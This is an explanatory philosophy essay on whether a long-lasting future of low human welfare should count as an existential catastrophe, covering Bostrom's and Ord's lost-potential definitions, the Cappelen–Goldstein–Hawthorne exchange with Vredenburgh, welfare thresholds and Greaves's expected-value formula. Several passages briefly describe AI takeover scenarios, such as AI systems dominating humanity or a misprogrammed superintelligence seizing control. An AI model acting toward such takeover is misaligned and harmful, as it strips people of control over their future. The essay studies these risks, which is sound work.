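# Persistent Low Human Welfare and the Definition of Existential Risk

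## What existential risk means and how the dispute over low welfare arose

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Such an event is called an existential catastrophe. Human extinction is the clearest example, but the standard definitions also include some futures in which people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Possible causes include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on the subject, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, according to the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette*.

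It is unclear how these definitions apply to a future in which humans survive for a very long time but their lives go very badly. Philosophers use "welfare" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, so this is a persistent low-welfare future. The dispute over whether it should count as an existential catastrophe arose in 2025, in an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. The answer makes less difference to some definitions than to others, because several already cover much human misery.

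### Disasters with and without recovery

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It covers any event that could seriously damage human wellbeing across the world, whether or not humanity could later recover. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, apply the distinction to the collapse of civilisation. They classify a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible, and as a global catastrophe if it is global but people can rebuild.

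Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal if it affects one person, local if it affects a particular population, and global if it affects all of humankind and its successors. Its intensity is either endurable or terminal. People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom used "existential" only for risks that are both global and terminal.

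Bostrom's smaller-scale examples show that a terminal harm need not kill anyone. For a single person he listed a lifetime prison sentence next to death and severe brain injury, and for a local group he listed permanent enslavement next to genocide. These prisoners and slaves are alive, but they have permanently lost the life they hoped for, and that permanence is much of what makes the harm terminal. Although a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, Bostrom classed it as a global endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover from it. The same regime could still be terminal for many individuals and for the peoples it persecuted.

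### Bostrom and Ord on lost potential

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This is a loss-of-potential definition, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of the good future humanity could have had, with or without extinction. The first half of the quotation alone would give an extinction-only definition, which counts only the premature end of humanity, or of its successors, as an existential catastrophe.

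Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, roughly a stage at which technology has extended people's capacities far beyond present limits. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from nearly everything of value.

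Many low-welfare futures fit into this scheme. A society that falls back to primitive conditions and never recovers is a crunch. Bostrom's shrieks include a stable, repressive world government and a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. But he also classed the world of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a crunch, though most of Huxley's characters are content. Huxley's comfortable citizens belong in the same class as the hungry survivors of a nuclear war because both have permanently lost the potential to develop further. The classification does not depend directly on how people feel or how well they live.

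Bostrom acknowledged that judgements about welfare enter indirectly, because nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without some view of what is desirable. He noted that if the desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to a flourishing posthuman world would be an existential disaster if it came eighty years late, since almost all of them would have died. He declined to settle whether it must include them. He also conceded that the class of bangs depends on an assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were worse, extinction would not be a disaster. That assumption is easy to accept for the lives most people now hope for, but much harder to accept for a world in which nearly every life goes very badly.

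In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) Bostrom revised both the definition and the classes. The new definition, which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes, covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". The revised classes depend on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. They correspond roughly to the classes of 2002:

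| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a form so bad and so impossible to repair that little good comes of it | Shriek |
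| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | Whimper |

Permanent subsistence would be an example of permanent stagnation, and a high-technology tyranny that could never be overthrown would be an example of flawed realisation. In both cases, large numbers of people could survive but live miserable lives.

Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Like Bostrom, he does not tie the idea to our biological species. Convergence Analysis, a research group, reproduces his explanation that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Under both definitions, the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by worthy descendants would therefore not be an existential catastrophe.

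In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explained that losing humanity's potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. A state of the world is locked in when it has become practically impossible to reverse. He sorted existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation remains but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

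Most persistent low-welfare futures would fall under that last heading, dystopia, if they are permanent. Ord divided dystopias further by how many of the people living in them want them, and the EA Forum's entry on dystopia gives examples. An enforced dystopia, which only some people want, resembles the regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but it persists because no one can escape it on their own. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which every citizen hates two rules but helps enforce them: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule.

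A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want, so the value of a future can differ from the welfare of the people in it. The EA Forum entry uses an example from Bostrom, who imagined an advanced society of complex and intelligent machines in which no being is conscious. On many theories of welfare, nobody in that society is badly off, because nobody has any welfare. According to the entry, a classical utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total happiness minus suffering, might also have to call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever as the most privileged citizens of rich countries live today, since far better worlds would have been possible. A definition based on lost potential can thus include futures without misery, and it can exclude one in which a population suffers for several thousand years and then recovers, since that population may have kept its long-term potential the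 whole time. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys more exact versions of the idea, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value.

### The four outcomes in "AI Survival Stories"

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne asked the narrower question of whether AI will destroy humanity. They examined an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way one of these premises could be false. For instance, scientific barriers might halt progress, or humans might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They used the probabilities of these stories to estimate P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. Because this estimate depends on what "destroy" means, they first distinguished four outcomes.

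Cappelen and colleagues considered a period of a few thousand years and counted extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as ways humanity fails to survive. They did not count loss of control alone. Extinction is the end of all human life, and near-extinction is a drastic fall in the human population over thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their future. In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may still leave people much freedom in their personal lives.

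They did not present this list as the only correct one. They pointed out that a stricter definition of doom makes doom less probable, and that readers can substitute their own terms. They defined catastrophe as AI systems killing millions of people or more, and said that readers who care more about this can estimate a "P(gloom)" instead.

The 2025 list does not include potential or value. It describes what happens to people within a long but limited period, whereas Bostrom and Ord asked what becomes of humanity's prospects for all time. Each approach can count an outcome as existential when the other does not. If AI systems dominated every human life for two thousand years and then lost control, the episode would seem to count as existential on the 2025 list, since its wording does not require the loss of autonomy to be permanent. Bostrom would have to call it endurable if humanity then recovered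 fully. If humanity instead remained free and comfortable but never advanced beyond present technology, Bostrom would call the outcome a crunch, while Cappelen and his co-authors would consider it an ordinary case of survival.

Low welfare can fall entirely outside the list. People may be numerous and able to make real choices about their lives, yet still be hungry, ill and short of everything they need. Loss of autonomy would cover many of the worst cases, since a population under total domination would probably also live badly, but those cases would count because of the domination rather than the low welfare.

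### Vredenburgh's comment and the reply

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, pointed out this gap in a comment titled *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She praised Cappelen and his co-authors for making clear what they meant by an existential threat, which many writers on AI leave vague, but observed that reductions in wellbeing were "notably absent" from their account. They had assumed that AI systems may well compete with humans for resources. Vredenburgh asked what would follow if that competition left humans with enough to survive but too little to live well. She argued that average wellbeing could then be so low that the situation would be on a par with extinction or a serious and widespread loss of autonomy, and should be classified the same way.

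Vredenburgh's proposal amounts to a welfare-inclusive definition, on which persistent low human welfare counts in its own right, alongside extinction and the other recognised outcomes. Bostrom and Ord include many of the same futures, but they treat a miserable population as evidence or a consequence of a lost future, whereas she classes the outcome with extinction because people's welfare is low.

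Vredenburgh did not consider the omission a grave fault, and thought the missing outcome could easily be added to the model. She was more concerned about the habit of thought she suspected behind it. People debating AI safety tend to picture a decisive blow from agents with centralised control over the means of destruction. Drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she pointed to harms that accumulate as AI spreads through many connected institutions and weakens them, much as a banking system becomes fragile before a crisis.

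Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne published their reply to Vredenburgh and several other critics in December 2025. They acknowledged that their definition had not included "long-term low welfare levels". They treated the matter as one of conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing and improving concepts by asking which ones we should use, not only what a word now means. On this approach, "existential risk" can be made precise in several ways, and each may be more useful for some purposes than for others. They also gave brief reasons to think that a low-welfare future is less likely than extinction.

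Cappelen and colleagues added the term "long-term." Vredenburgh had described how low average wellbeing might fall, but not how long it would have to stay there. Without a minimum duration, a terrible decade might qualify. Cappelen and colleagues also separated the level of welfare from the speed of the disaster, since a sudden nuclear war could leave survivors at bare subsistence and a slow build-up of AI power could end in extinction. They did not address Vredenburgh's claim that the two outcomes might be equally bad.

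The first open question is how bad a persistent low-welfare future would be, and whether it could be as bad as extinction. Answering it would not by itself decide which definition to use. Someone might agree that such a future would be as bad as extinction and still want to reserve the term "existential risk" for losses that humanity can never reverse, or for the end of humanity alone. Another question is how likely such a future is, which bears directly on P(doom). Adding low-welfare futures to the outcomes counted as doom raises the total probability only by the probability of those not already counted under another name.

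## How low welfare must be, for whom and for how long

Vredenburgh compared low welfare with extinction and called it "unacceptably low", which conveys how bad the outcome would be but does not specify a threshold. The comparison also risks being circular. If a low-welfare future is defined as one on a par with extinction, the claim that it is as bad as extinction is trivially true. Testing that claim requires a description of the future that does not assume it is as bad as extinction. The description must specify what welfare consists in, whose welfare counts, which statistic represents the population, how low welfare must be, how long it must stay low, and how small the chance of recovery must be.

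### Theories of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes three main kinds of theory. Hedonists believe that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists believe that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective list theorists believe that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in their own right, not merely as sources of pleasure or objects of desire.

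The choice of welfare theory makes little difference to how we judge most of the futures that people fear. People who are hungry, ill and afraid are in pain, lack what they want, and have little opportunity for knowledge or friendship. The theories disagree much more about people who are content with a life that looks bad from the outside.

In *Brave New World*, the rulers condition citizens from birth to like their place in society and give them a drug that keeps them happy. A hedonist has to conclude that these citizens have high welfare. So does a desire theorist who considers only what people currently want, because the rulers have shaped people to want what they can get. An objective list theorist can disagree, since autonomy, or living one's own life reflectively, plausibly belongs on the list. But a list that also includes pleasure might still give the citizens a middling score. It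 is easier to class their world as a loss of autonomy than as a case of low welfare, because whether people have lost autonomy does not depend on how well off they are.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give someone whatever experiences they most valued for the rest of their life, without their knowing they were connected to it. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not only to have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine would be useful even if hedonism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against quickly dismissing hedonism because of this example, so the thought experiment does not settle whether a contented, managed population is badly off.

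Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a milder case, which they call "ikigai risks" after a Japanese word for a person's purpose in life. In this scenario, AI systems become better than humans at every activity that used to give life meaning, and people are safe and comfortable but lack direction. An objective list theorist who values accomplishment would count this as a loss. But only a very demanding list would imply that such lives go very badly overall.

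### Adaptation to bad conditions

People can also grow used to bad conditions and then report that they are content. They may really feel fine, in which case a hedonist would conclude that their welfare has risen. They may instead have lowered their standards and call their lives satisfactory despite a great deal of pain. Or they may be content only because they know of nothing else.

The last possibility is a familiar problem for desire theories. In a standard example, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives would be like, so he chooses to stay. His choice satisfies his desire, but he might be better off leaving. Many desire theorists therefore appeal to what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. This only partly solves the problem, because on such a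 theory people benefit only from getting things they actually want. Giving freedom to people who have never conceived of it would not benefit them until they began to want it.

In a related case, Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. If each satisfied desire makes a life better, becoming an addict improves one's life. By the same reasoning, a government could raise its subjects' welfare by creating cravings in them and then satisfying those cravings. Desire theorists can avoid this result by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

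Social scientists often measure life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their own life. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argues that theories which equate welfare with life satisfaction are desire theories of this whole-life kind, and that they are implausible. On such a theory, sincere contentment nearly settles how well a person's life is going, even in a population that has adapted to poverty or tyranny.

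A definition of low welfare should not require the people affected to notice that anything is wrong. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on longtermist terminology, points out that if people want the dystopia they live in, perhaps none of them will recognise it as a catastrophe. Ord's examples of such dystopias include a world that forever fails to recognise some serious form of injustice. The victims might have low welfare on an objective list theory even though they and everyone else consider their treatment normal.

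### Whose lives, and which statistic

Vredenburgh's proposal concerns human welfare, so the calculation should exclude AI systems, which might be enormously numerous in the world she had in mind. Suppose welfare runs from −100 to 100, with 0 as the zero level, and ten billion humans live at −50 alongside a trillion digital minds at 50. The average over everyone is about 49, although every human life is terrible. If humanity has successors who count as part of it, as Ord's definition allows, the human figure should include their lives. The welfare of other minds and animals should be calculated separately.

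Averages cause trouble even among humans. Vredenburgh wrote that each human life might have a low level of wellbeing "on average", which could refer to an average across people or to an average across the years of each life. On the more natural reading it is an average across people. Such an average can be the same for very different populations:

| Population | Average | Median | Share of lives below 5 |
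|---|---|---|---|
| One billion people at 90, nine billion at 0 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| Ten billion people at 9 | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| One billion people at 90, nine billion at −5 | 4.5 | −5 | 90% |
| One billion people at −100, nine billion at 10 | −1 | 10 | 10% |

The top two populations have the same average welfare. In one, most people have lives of no value to themselves while a minority live splendidly, and in the other, everyone has a modestly good life. In the third, the average is above zero although nine in ten people have lives that are bad for them. In the fourth, the extreme misery of one person in ten pulls the average below zero. This last case would be an appalling injustice, but it is odd to call it a future in which humanity in general lives badly.

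The share of people below a threshold shows how common low welfare is, which the average hides, but it ignores how far below the threshold people fall. Nine billion people at −5 and nine billion at −80 give the same share. Anyone who uses the share should therefore also report how far below the threshold people are.

The share of people with low welfare also depends on whether welfare is measured at a moment or over a whole life. In a stable society where everyone has twenty terrible years followed by sixty very good ones, about a quarter of the population is miserable at any time, but everyone may have a good life overall. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare at a particular time is a meaningful quantity. For a future that lasts many generations, lifetime welfare is the more useful measure, because it distinguishes temporary hardship from hardship that people never escape.

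### The zero level

The zero level is an obvious candidate for the threshold, because a life below it is bad for the person who lives it. It is hard to say exactly what this means. Parfit described a bad life as "worse than nothing", and in *Better than nothing*, Brown (2023) examined several ways to make sense of the phrase.

One proposal is that a life is bad if it would have been better for the person living it never to have existed. Brown objects that someone who never exists has no life to compare with the actual one. Another proposal is that a life is bad if it contains more bad than good. Brown tests this on a version of hedonism that gives pain twice the weight of pleasure. A life with *x* units of pleasure and *y* units of pain then has a value of *x* − 2*y*. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain has a value of −4, while a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a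 value of −3. If we compare only the amounts of pleasure and pain, the first life is good and the second is bad, even though the first has the lower value.

Comparing each life with an empty one, such as a life spent in a permanent coma without pleasure or pain, works better. The empty life has a value of 0, so both of Brown's examples are bad lives. This method suits theories that add up the good and bad things in a life. Brown points out that other theories may offer no way to identify an empty life, and that some people would consider a life without pleasure bad in itself.

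Researchers have also tried to find the zero level by asking people. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates on scales from 0 to 10. They range from 0.56 to 6.05, with a mean of 2.82. Much of the variation comes from how the question is worded. In one British pilot study, people asked when life would stop being worth living gave an average of 1.26, while those asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance gave 5.30. Most of the samples were small, but a survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the United Kingdom gave estimates of 2.39 and 2.54.

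These differences can reverse a conclusion. If everyone in a future population rated their life satisfaction at 4, their lives would all be good if the zero level were 2.82 and bad if it were 5. Dupret and Plant see difficulties at both ends of the range, because a zero level of 5 implies that extending the lives of many people now alive would be bad, and a zero level of 0 implies that even a life of constant agony could never be bad. They suggest that the right zero level may depend on which theory of welfare is correct, in which case surveys alone could not settle it.

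### Subsistence in the past

Cappelen and his co-authors give the example of survivors at "mere subsistence", which suggests a more concrete threshold. But on many accounts, most people before industrialisation lived not far from subsistence, so a threshold at that level might class much of human history as a catastrophe.

In *Global extreme poverty*, Moatsos estimated how many people in each country could not afford a tiny living space, enough food to avoid malnutrition and minimal heating. By his figures, 76% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty in 1820. The rate first fell below half in the mid-1950s and reached 10% in 2018. If welfare counts as low when most people live in extreme poverty, then the world's welfare was low for at least 135 years.

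The early figures are weak. Moatsos gave his data for 1820 and 1870 the lowest of four quality grades in every region, and the food prices he used begin only in 1924. In *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, Sullivan and Hickel (2023) reject the wider view that extreme poverty is humanity's natural condition. They criticise Moatsos for inferring the incomes of the poor from the growth of national income, which they consider a poor measure of what people grew for themselves or got from common land.

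Sullivan and Hickel prefer estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen, which are much lower than Moatsos's. Allen concluded that extreme poverty in England was no higher than 20–30% in 1290 and had disappeared by the nineteenth century, whereas Moatsos put the British rate at 80% in 1820. For India, Allen's estimate is 23% in 1810 and Moatsos's is 65% in 1820, although Allen's figure rests on surveys of one region, Bihar. Sullivan and Hickel also found that unskilled urban labourers could usually support a family of four above the poverty line by working 250 days a year, except during upheavals such as famine, war and colonial dispossession. Urban wages are indirect evidence about the rural majority. Still, in Monthly Review, Sullivan and Hickel doubted that even 75% of people were extremely poor before capitalism.

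Both sides are measuring access to goods, not welfare. Allen found that enslaved people in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century consumed slightly more than the poverty line required. A threshold based on subsistence would therefore leave them out, although slavery is among the clearest examples of a terrible life. Conversely, a peasant family below the line may have had affection, religion and festivals that made life good for them. When researchers asked 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point life becomes worse than dying, the average answer was 0.56 out of 10, the lowest figure in Dupret and Plant's collection. The sample is too small to establish much, but it does not support the idea that poor people generally consider their lives not worth living.

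If the threshold is the zero level instead, the past counts as a catastrophe only if most past lives were bad for the people who lived them, which cannot be inferred from the poverty figures. Someone who prefers a subsistence threshold could reply that the past was no catastrophe because humanity eventually escaped poverty, but this makes the definition depend on recovery. They could add that a catastrophe is an event, and early humans did not fall into poverty from a better condition, but this would exclude a miserable future if people had never lived any better.

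A relative threshold deals with the past more directly. It treats welfare as low when it falls far short of what people could attain. Nobody in 1820 could have given the world's population modern medicine, so low living standards then need not count as low welfare. The same standards would count in a future with advanced technology and ample resources, because people could have lived much better.

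But a relative threshold gives strange results in other cases. If people could live at 90 but live at 40, they fall far short of what is attainable, even though their lives are good. If survivors on a ruined planet live at −20 and nothing better is possible, they do not fall short. The relative threshold measures how much people have lost, which loss-of-potential definitions already describe. An absolute threshold better fits a definition on which low welfare counts in its own right.

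### Related outcomes

Several other outcomes often come together with low welfare, but each can occur without it.

| Outcome | How it could occur without low human welfare | How human welfare could be low without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | Rulers keep a managed population happy, and hedonism is true | People make their own choices but lack food and medicine |
| Loss of control | AI systems govern, but people live freely and comfortably | Human tyrants oppress nearly everyone |
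| Collapse to subsistence | Survivors form small communities with close ties and good lives | A wealthy, high-technology regime enslaves its subjects |
| Permanent stagnation | Everyone lives comfortably at today's level of technology for ever | A technologically mature society makes most people miserable |
| Astronomical suffering | Humans flourish while vast numbers of digital minds suffer | A few million people live wretchedly for a thousand years |

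The last row concerns suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A 2017 definition required far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, the source of that definition later changed the requirement to suffering that is significant relative to the amount we should expect in the future. Under the 2017 wording, a galaxy full of happy people with occasional headaches could have qualified because there would be so many headaches.

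Grey and Segerie treat suffering risks as a special class of existential risks. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* calls this a mistake, because humanity might fulfil its potential in a universe that is three-quarters full of happiness and one-quarter full of suffering. That depends on how far happiness can outweigh suffering. On either view, suffering risks differ from persistent low human welfare in who suffers and how much. Those who suffer need not be human, and could be simulations that an AI system runs after humans are extinct. Suffering risks also require an astronomical amount of suffering, and a small human population could live very badly for centuries without coming close to that amount.

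### Duration, recovery and a working definition

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not say how many years low welfare must last to count as "long-term". Grey and Segerie reproduce a later version of Bostrom's scale, which distinguishes harms that affect many generations from harms that affect all or almost all future generations. A thousand years of misery followed by recovery would belong to the first group.

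If a miserable society has the same chance *r* of recovering in each century, the probability that its condition lasts at least *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability that it lasts a thousand years is about 35% if *r* is 10%, and about 90% if *r* is 1%. People living at the start cannot observe how long the condition will last, so they have to judge it by its prospects. Lock-in is the extreme case in which *r* is close to zero.

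A persistent low-welfare future can be defined as one in which humans survive but, for at least a thousand years, at least nine in ten people in every generation have lifetime welfare below a fixed threshold. A society has entered such a future if its chance of recovering within that period is at most 10%. The threshold is zero in a strict version of the definition and a low positive level, such as 10 on the scale from −100 to 100, in a broad version. The broad version also includes people who have enough to survive but whose lives are only slightly good for them.

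The numbers are conventions, and other values would be reasonable. A population of ten billion people who all live at a welfare level of 9 for a thousand years would meet the broad version of the definition but not the strict one. The definition also doesn't specify a theory of welfare, so whether it covers the society in *Brave New World* depends on which theory one accepts. A hedonist would exclude that society under either version, while someone who believes a life without autonomy is bad, however pleasant it feels, would include it under both.

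## Lost potential, lost value and the low-welfare futures they miss

Vredenburgh's proposal adds nothing if existing definitions of existential catastrophe already cover persistent low-welfare futures. There is some reason to think they do, because Greaves, in her survey of these definitions, lists a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people live in very low-welfare conditions among the outcomes that a good definition should cover. But on the definition she prefers, human welfare matters only through its effect on the total value of the future, so a future in which human lives go badly can still keep most of its value.

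### Why extinction is too narrow

Greaves starts with the extinction of the human species and finds two faults in it as a definition. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, as on Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, intelligent and sentient successors could replace our species without any loss of value. She also drops any reference to life on Earth, since people might live equally well on other planets, and does not count unrelated aliens as survivors. Her resulting definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

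She considers even this version too narrow, because other outcomes seem about as bad. Besides the totalitarian regime, she mentions a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people at any one time, though those people might live well. Each example involves a huge fall in total welfare, which can come from fewer lives, worse lives or both.

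Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) make a similar point about timing in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They imagine a regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, using mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took over, because from then on something was bound to wipe humanity out eventually. Under a definition that covers only extinction, however, the catastrophe is the eruption.

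### Value lost and expected value lost

One way to include these outcomes is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves takes that value to be the difference in value between the actual future and one in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes value that would exist anyway, such as the pleasures of distant aliens, but includes humanity's effects on animals and other beings.

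A definition of this kind depends on what actually happens, so nobody can be sure at the time whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe. The regime might collapse after ten years. The definition can also count harmless acts as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, and one of those people might become a permanent dictator a century later.

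Greaves points out that the standard examples of existential catastrophe would be ruled out if a catastrophe had to contain its own harm, as the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami includes the deaths it caused. Most of the value that humanity loses in a takeover or an early extinction lies in the centuries afterwards. She considers requiring the loss to be reasonably predictable, but thinks it may be more natural to use expected value.

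Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed that an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys much of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all the ways the future could go, weighted by their probabilities. They were thinking of a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's wording requires a permanent loss of potential, which makes it unclear whether the arrival of this regime counts. Calling it an existential catastrophe is odd because humanity might later recover completely, but not calling it one leaves out the kind of event that people should try to prevent.

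On the expected-value definition, the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. Suppose the future is worth 100 beforehand, and the regime leaves a 5% chance of full recovery and otherwise a future worth nothing. Expected value falls from 100 to 5. If the remaining chance then disappears, expected value falls to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as another existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe and suggest the origin of life as an earlier example.

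Greaves expresses the idea as a formula. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given *C*] > α (E[V] − E[V given *X*])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future, and *X* is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the amount of expected value that *C* would remove, and the bracket on the right is the amount that extinction would remove. The fraction α sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If the future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and α is 50%, an event counts if it removes more than 50.

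Greaves makes clear that the formula assumes extinction would be very bad. If the expected future were already worse than extinction, the right side would be negative, and even an event that changed nothing would qualify.

### Secret Lock-in

The formula does not specify which probabilities to use or what "given *C*" means. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly someone's evidence supports a claim. With these, she cannot define a catastrophe just as an event after which somebody's estimate of the future's value falls. Extinction leaves nobody to make an estimate, and people who survive a catastrophe may not know that it has happened.

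Greaves's main example is a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for the vast majority of people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the dictators have powerful AI technology that makes their rule permanent, and only their inner circle knows this. Greaves asks whether it would be an existential catastrophe if the population discovered the truth. Intuitively it would not, because the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and people would only be learning about it.

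The answer depends on what "given *C*" means. Suppose the population's evidence supports a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, and that a permanent dictatorship is worth 10 and a recovery is worth 100. The expected value of the future is then 91.

Conditioning on the discovery means keeping only the possibilities in which people make it and rescaling their probabilities. In nearly all of those possibilities, the regime is permanent. If the probability of permanence rises to 99%, expected value falls to 10.9, a loss of about 88%. With α at 50%, the discovery itself is therefore an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this would lead anyone to waste resources, because people cannot make bad news less likely without giving up the chance of good news. But she would prefer a definition that separates a catastrophe from evidence of one.

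Counterfactual imaging separates what a discovery causes from what it reveals. The method is to work out what would happen if people made the discovery, while holding fixed everything the discovery does not cause. Learning about a lock-in does not cause it, so the probability that the regime is permanent stays at 10% and expected value stays at 91. Much of the probability goes to possibilities in which people find convincing but misleading evidence. The discovery removes no expected value, so it does not count as an existential catastrophe. Decision theorists use the same method for choices that are evidence of a good outcome but do not help cause it.

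Under imaging, whether the takeover counts depends on how the event is described. Suppose that beforehand the future was worth 100, and people had good reason to think a dictatorship would have only a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", expected value falls only to about 91, so the takeover doesn't count. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed", expected value falls to 10, so the takeover does count.

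Greaves also considers using objective chances, which do not depend on anyone's evidence. These would have to come from theories about larger things, such as people and political systems, because if fundamental physics is deterministic, it always gives the actual future a probability of 1. Theories of this kind can assign a real chance to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put that chance at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In Secret Lock-in, the objective chance of recovery falls to almost nothing when the lock-in occurs, and the discovery does not reduce it further.

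Objective chances also make it easier to describe past catastrophes. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, their evidence in 2023 already includes it, so it makes no further difference to expected value. Greaves replies that we could judge the event by the evidence available before it happened. She worries mainly that biology, psychology and the social sciences may give different objective chances, and it is unclear which science should decide. She therefore leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging, but accepts that others might reasonably choose differently.

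The same choice affects when a persistent low-welfare future begins, because the starting point depends on how likely the society is to recover. If that likelihood is an objective chance, the people in Secret Lock-in have already entered such a future. If it is an evidential probability, they have not, because their evidence still favours recovery.

### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord wrote of lost potential rather than lost expected value. Greaves argues that the two are equivalent on the best interpretation of "potential", though she admits her argument is not conclusive.

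If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, humanity would almost never lose any, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. Greaves gives a more realistic example in which a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is as good as before, so under this definition humanity has kept all its potential. But if a recovery is worth 100 and the dictatorship is worth 0, expected value has fallen from 100 to 1.

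Potential might instead mean how well things would go, on average, if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that many catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are worrying because people will not act that way. If we assume ideal behaviour when calculating potential, we leave out outcomes that the definition should include. She concludes that potential has to reflect how likely good and bad futures actually are, which makes it equivalent to expected value.

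She finally prefers the definition "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She considers requiring permanence because of an unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the twenty-first century and tortures them all. The victims outnumber the people we should expect to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life then returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, yet it would be over within two centuries. To exclude this case, the definition must require that at every later time, a large part of the value still to come has been lost.

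### The test in numbers

The table applies the formula to four futures. The expected value of the future is 100 before each event, and extinction is worth 0. These figures represent the value of the whole future, not the welfare of one person.

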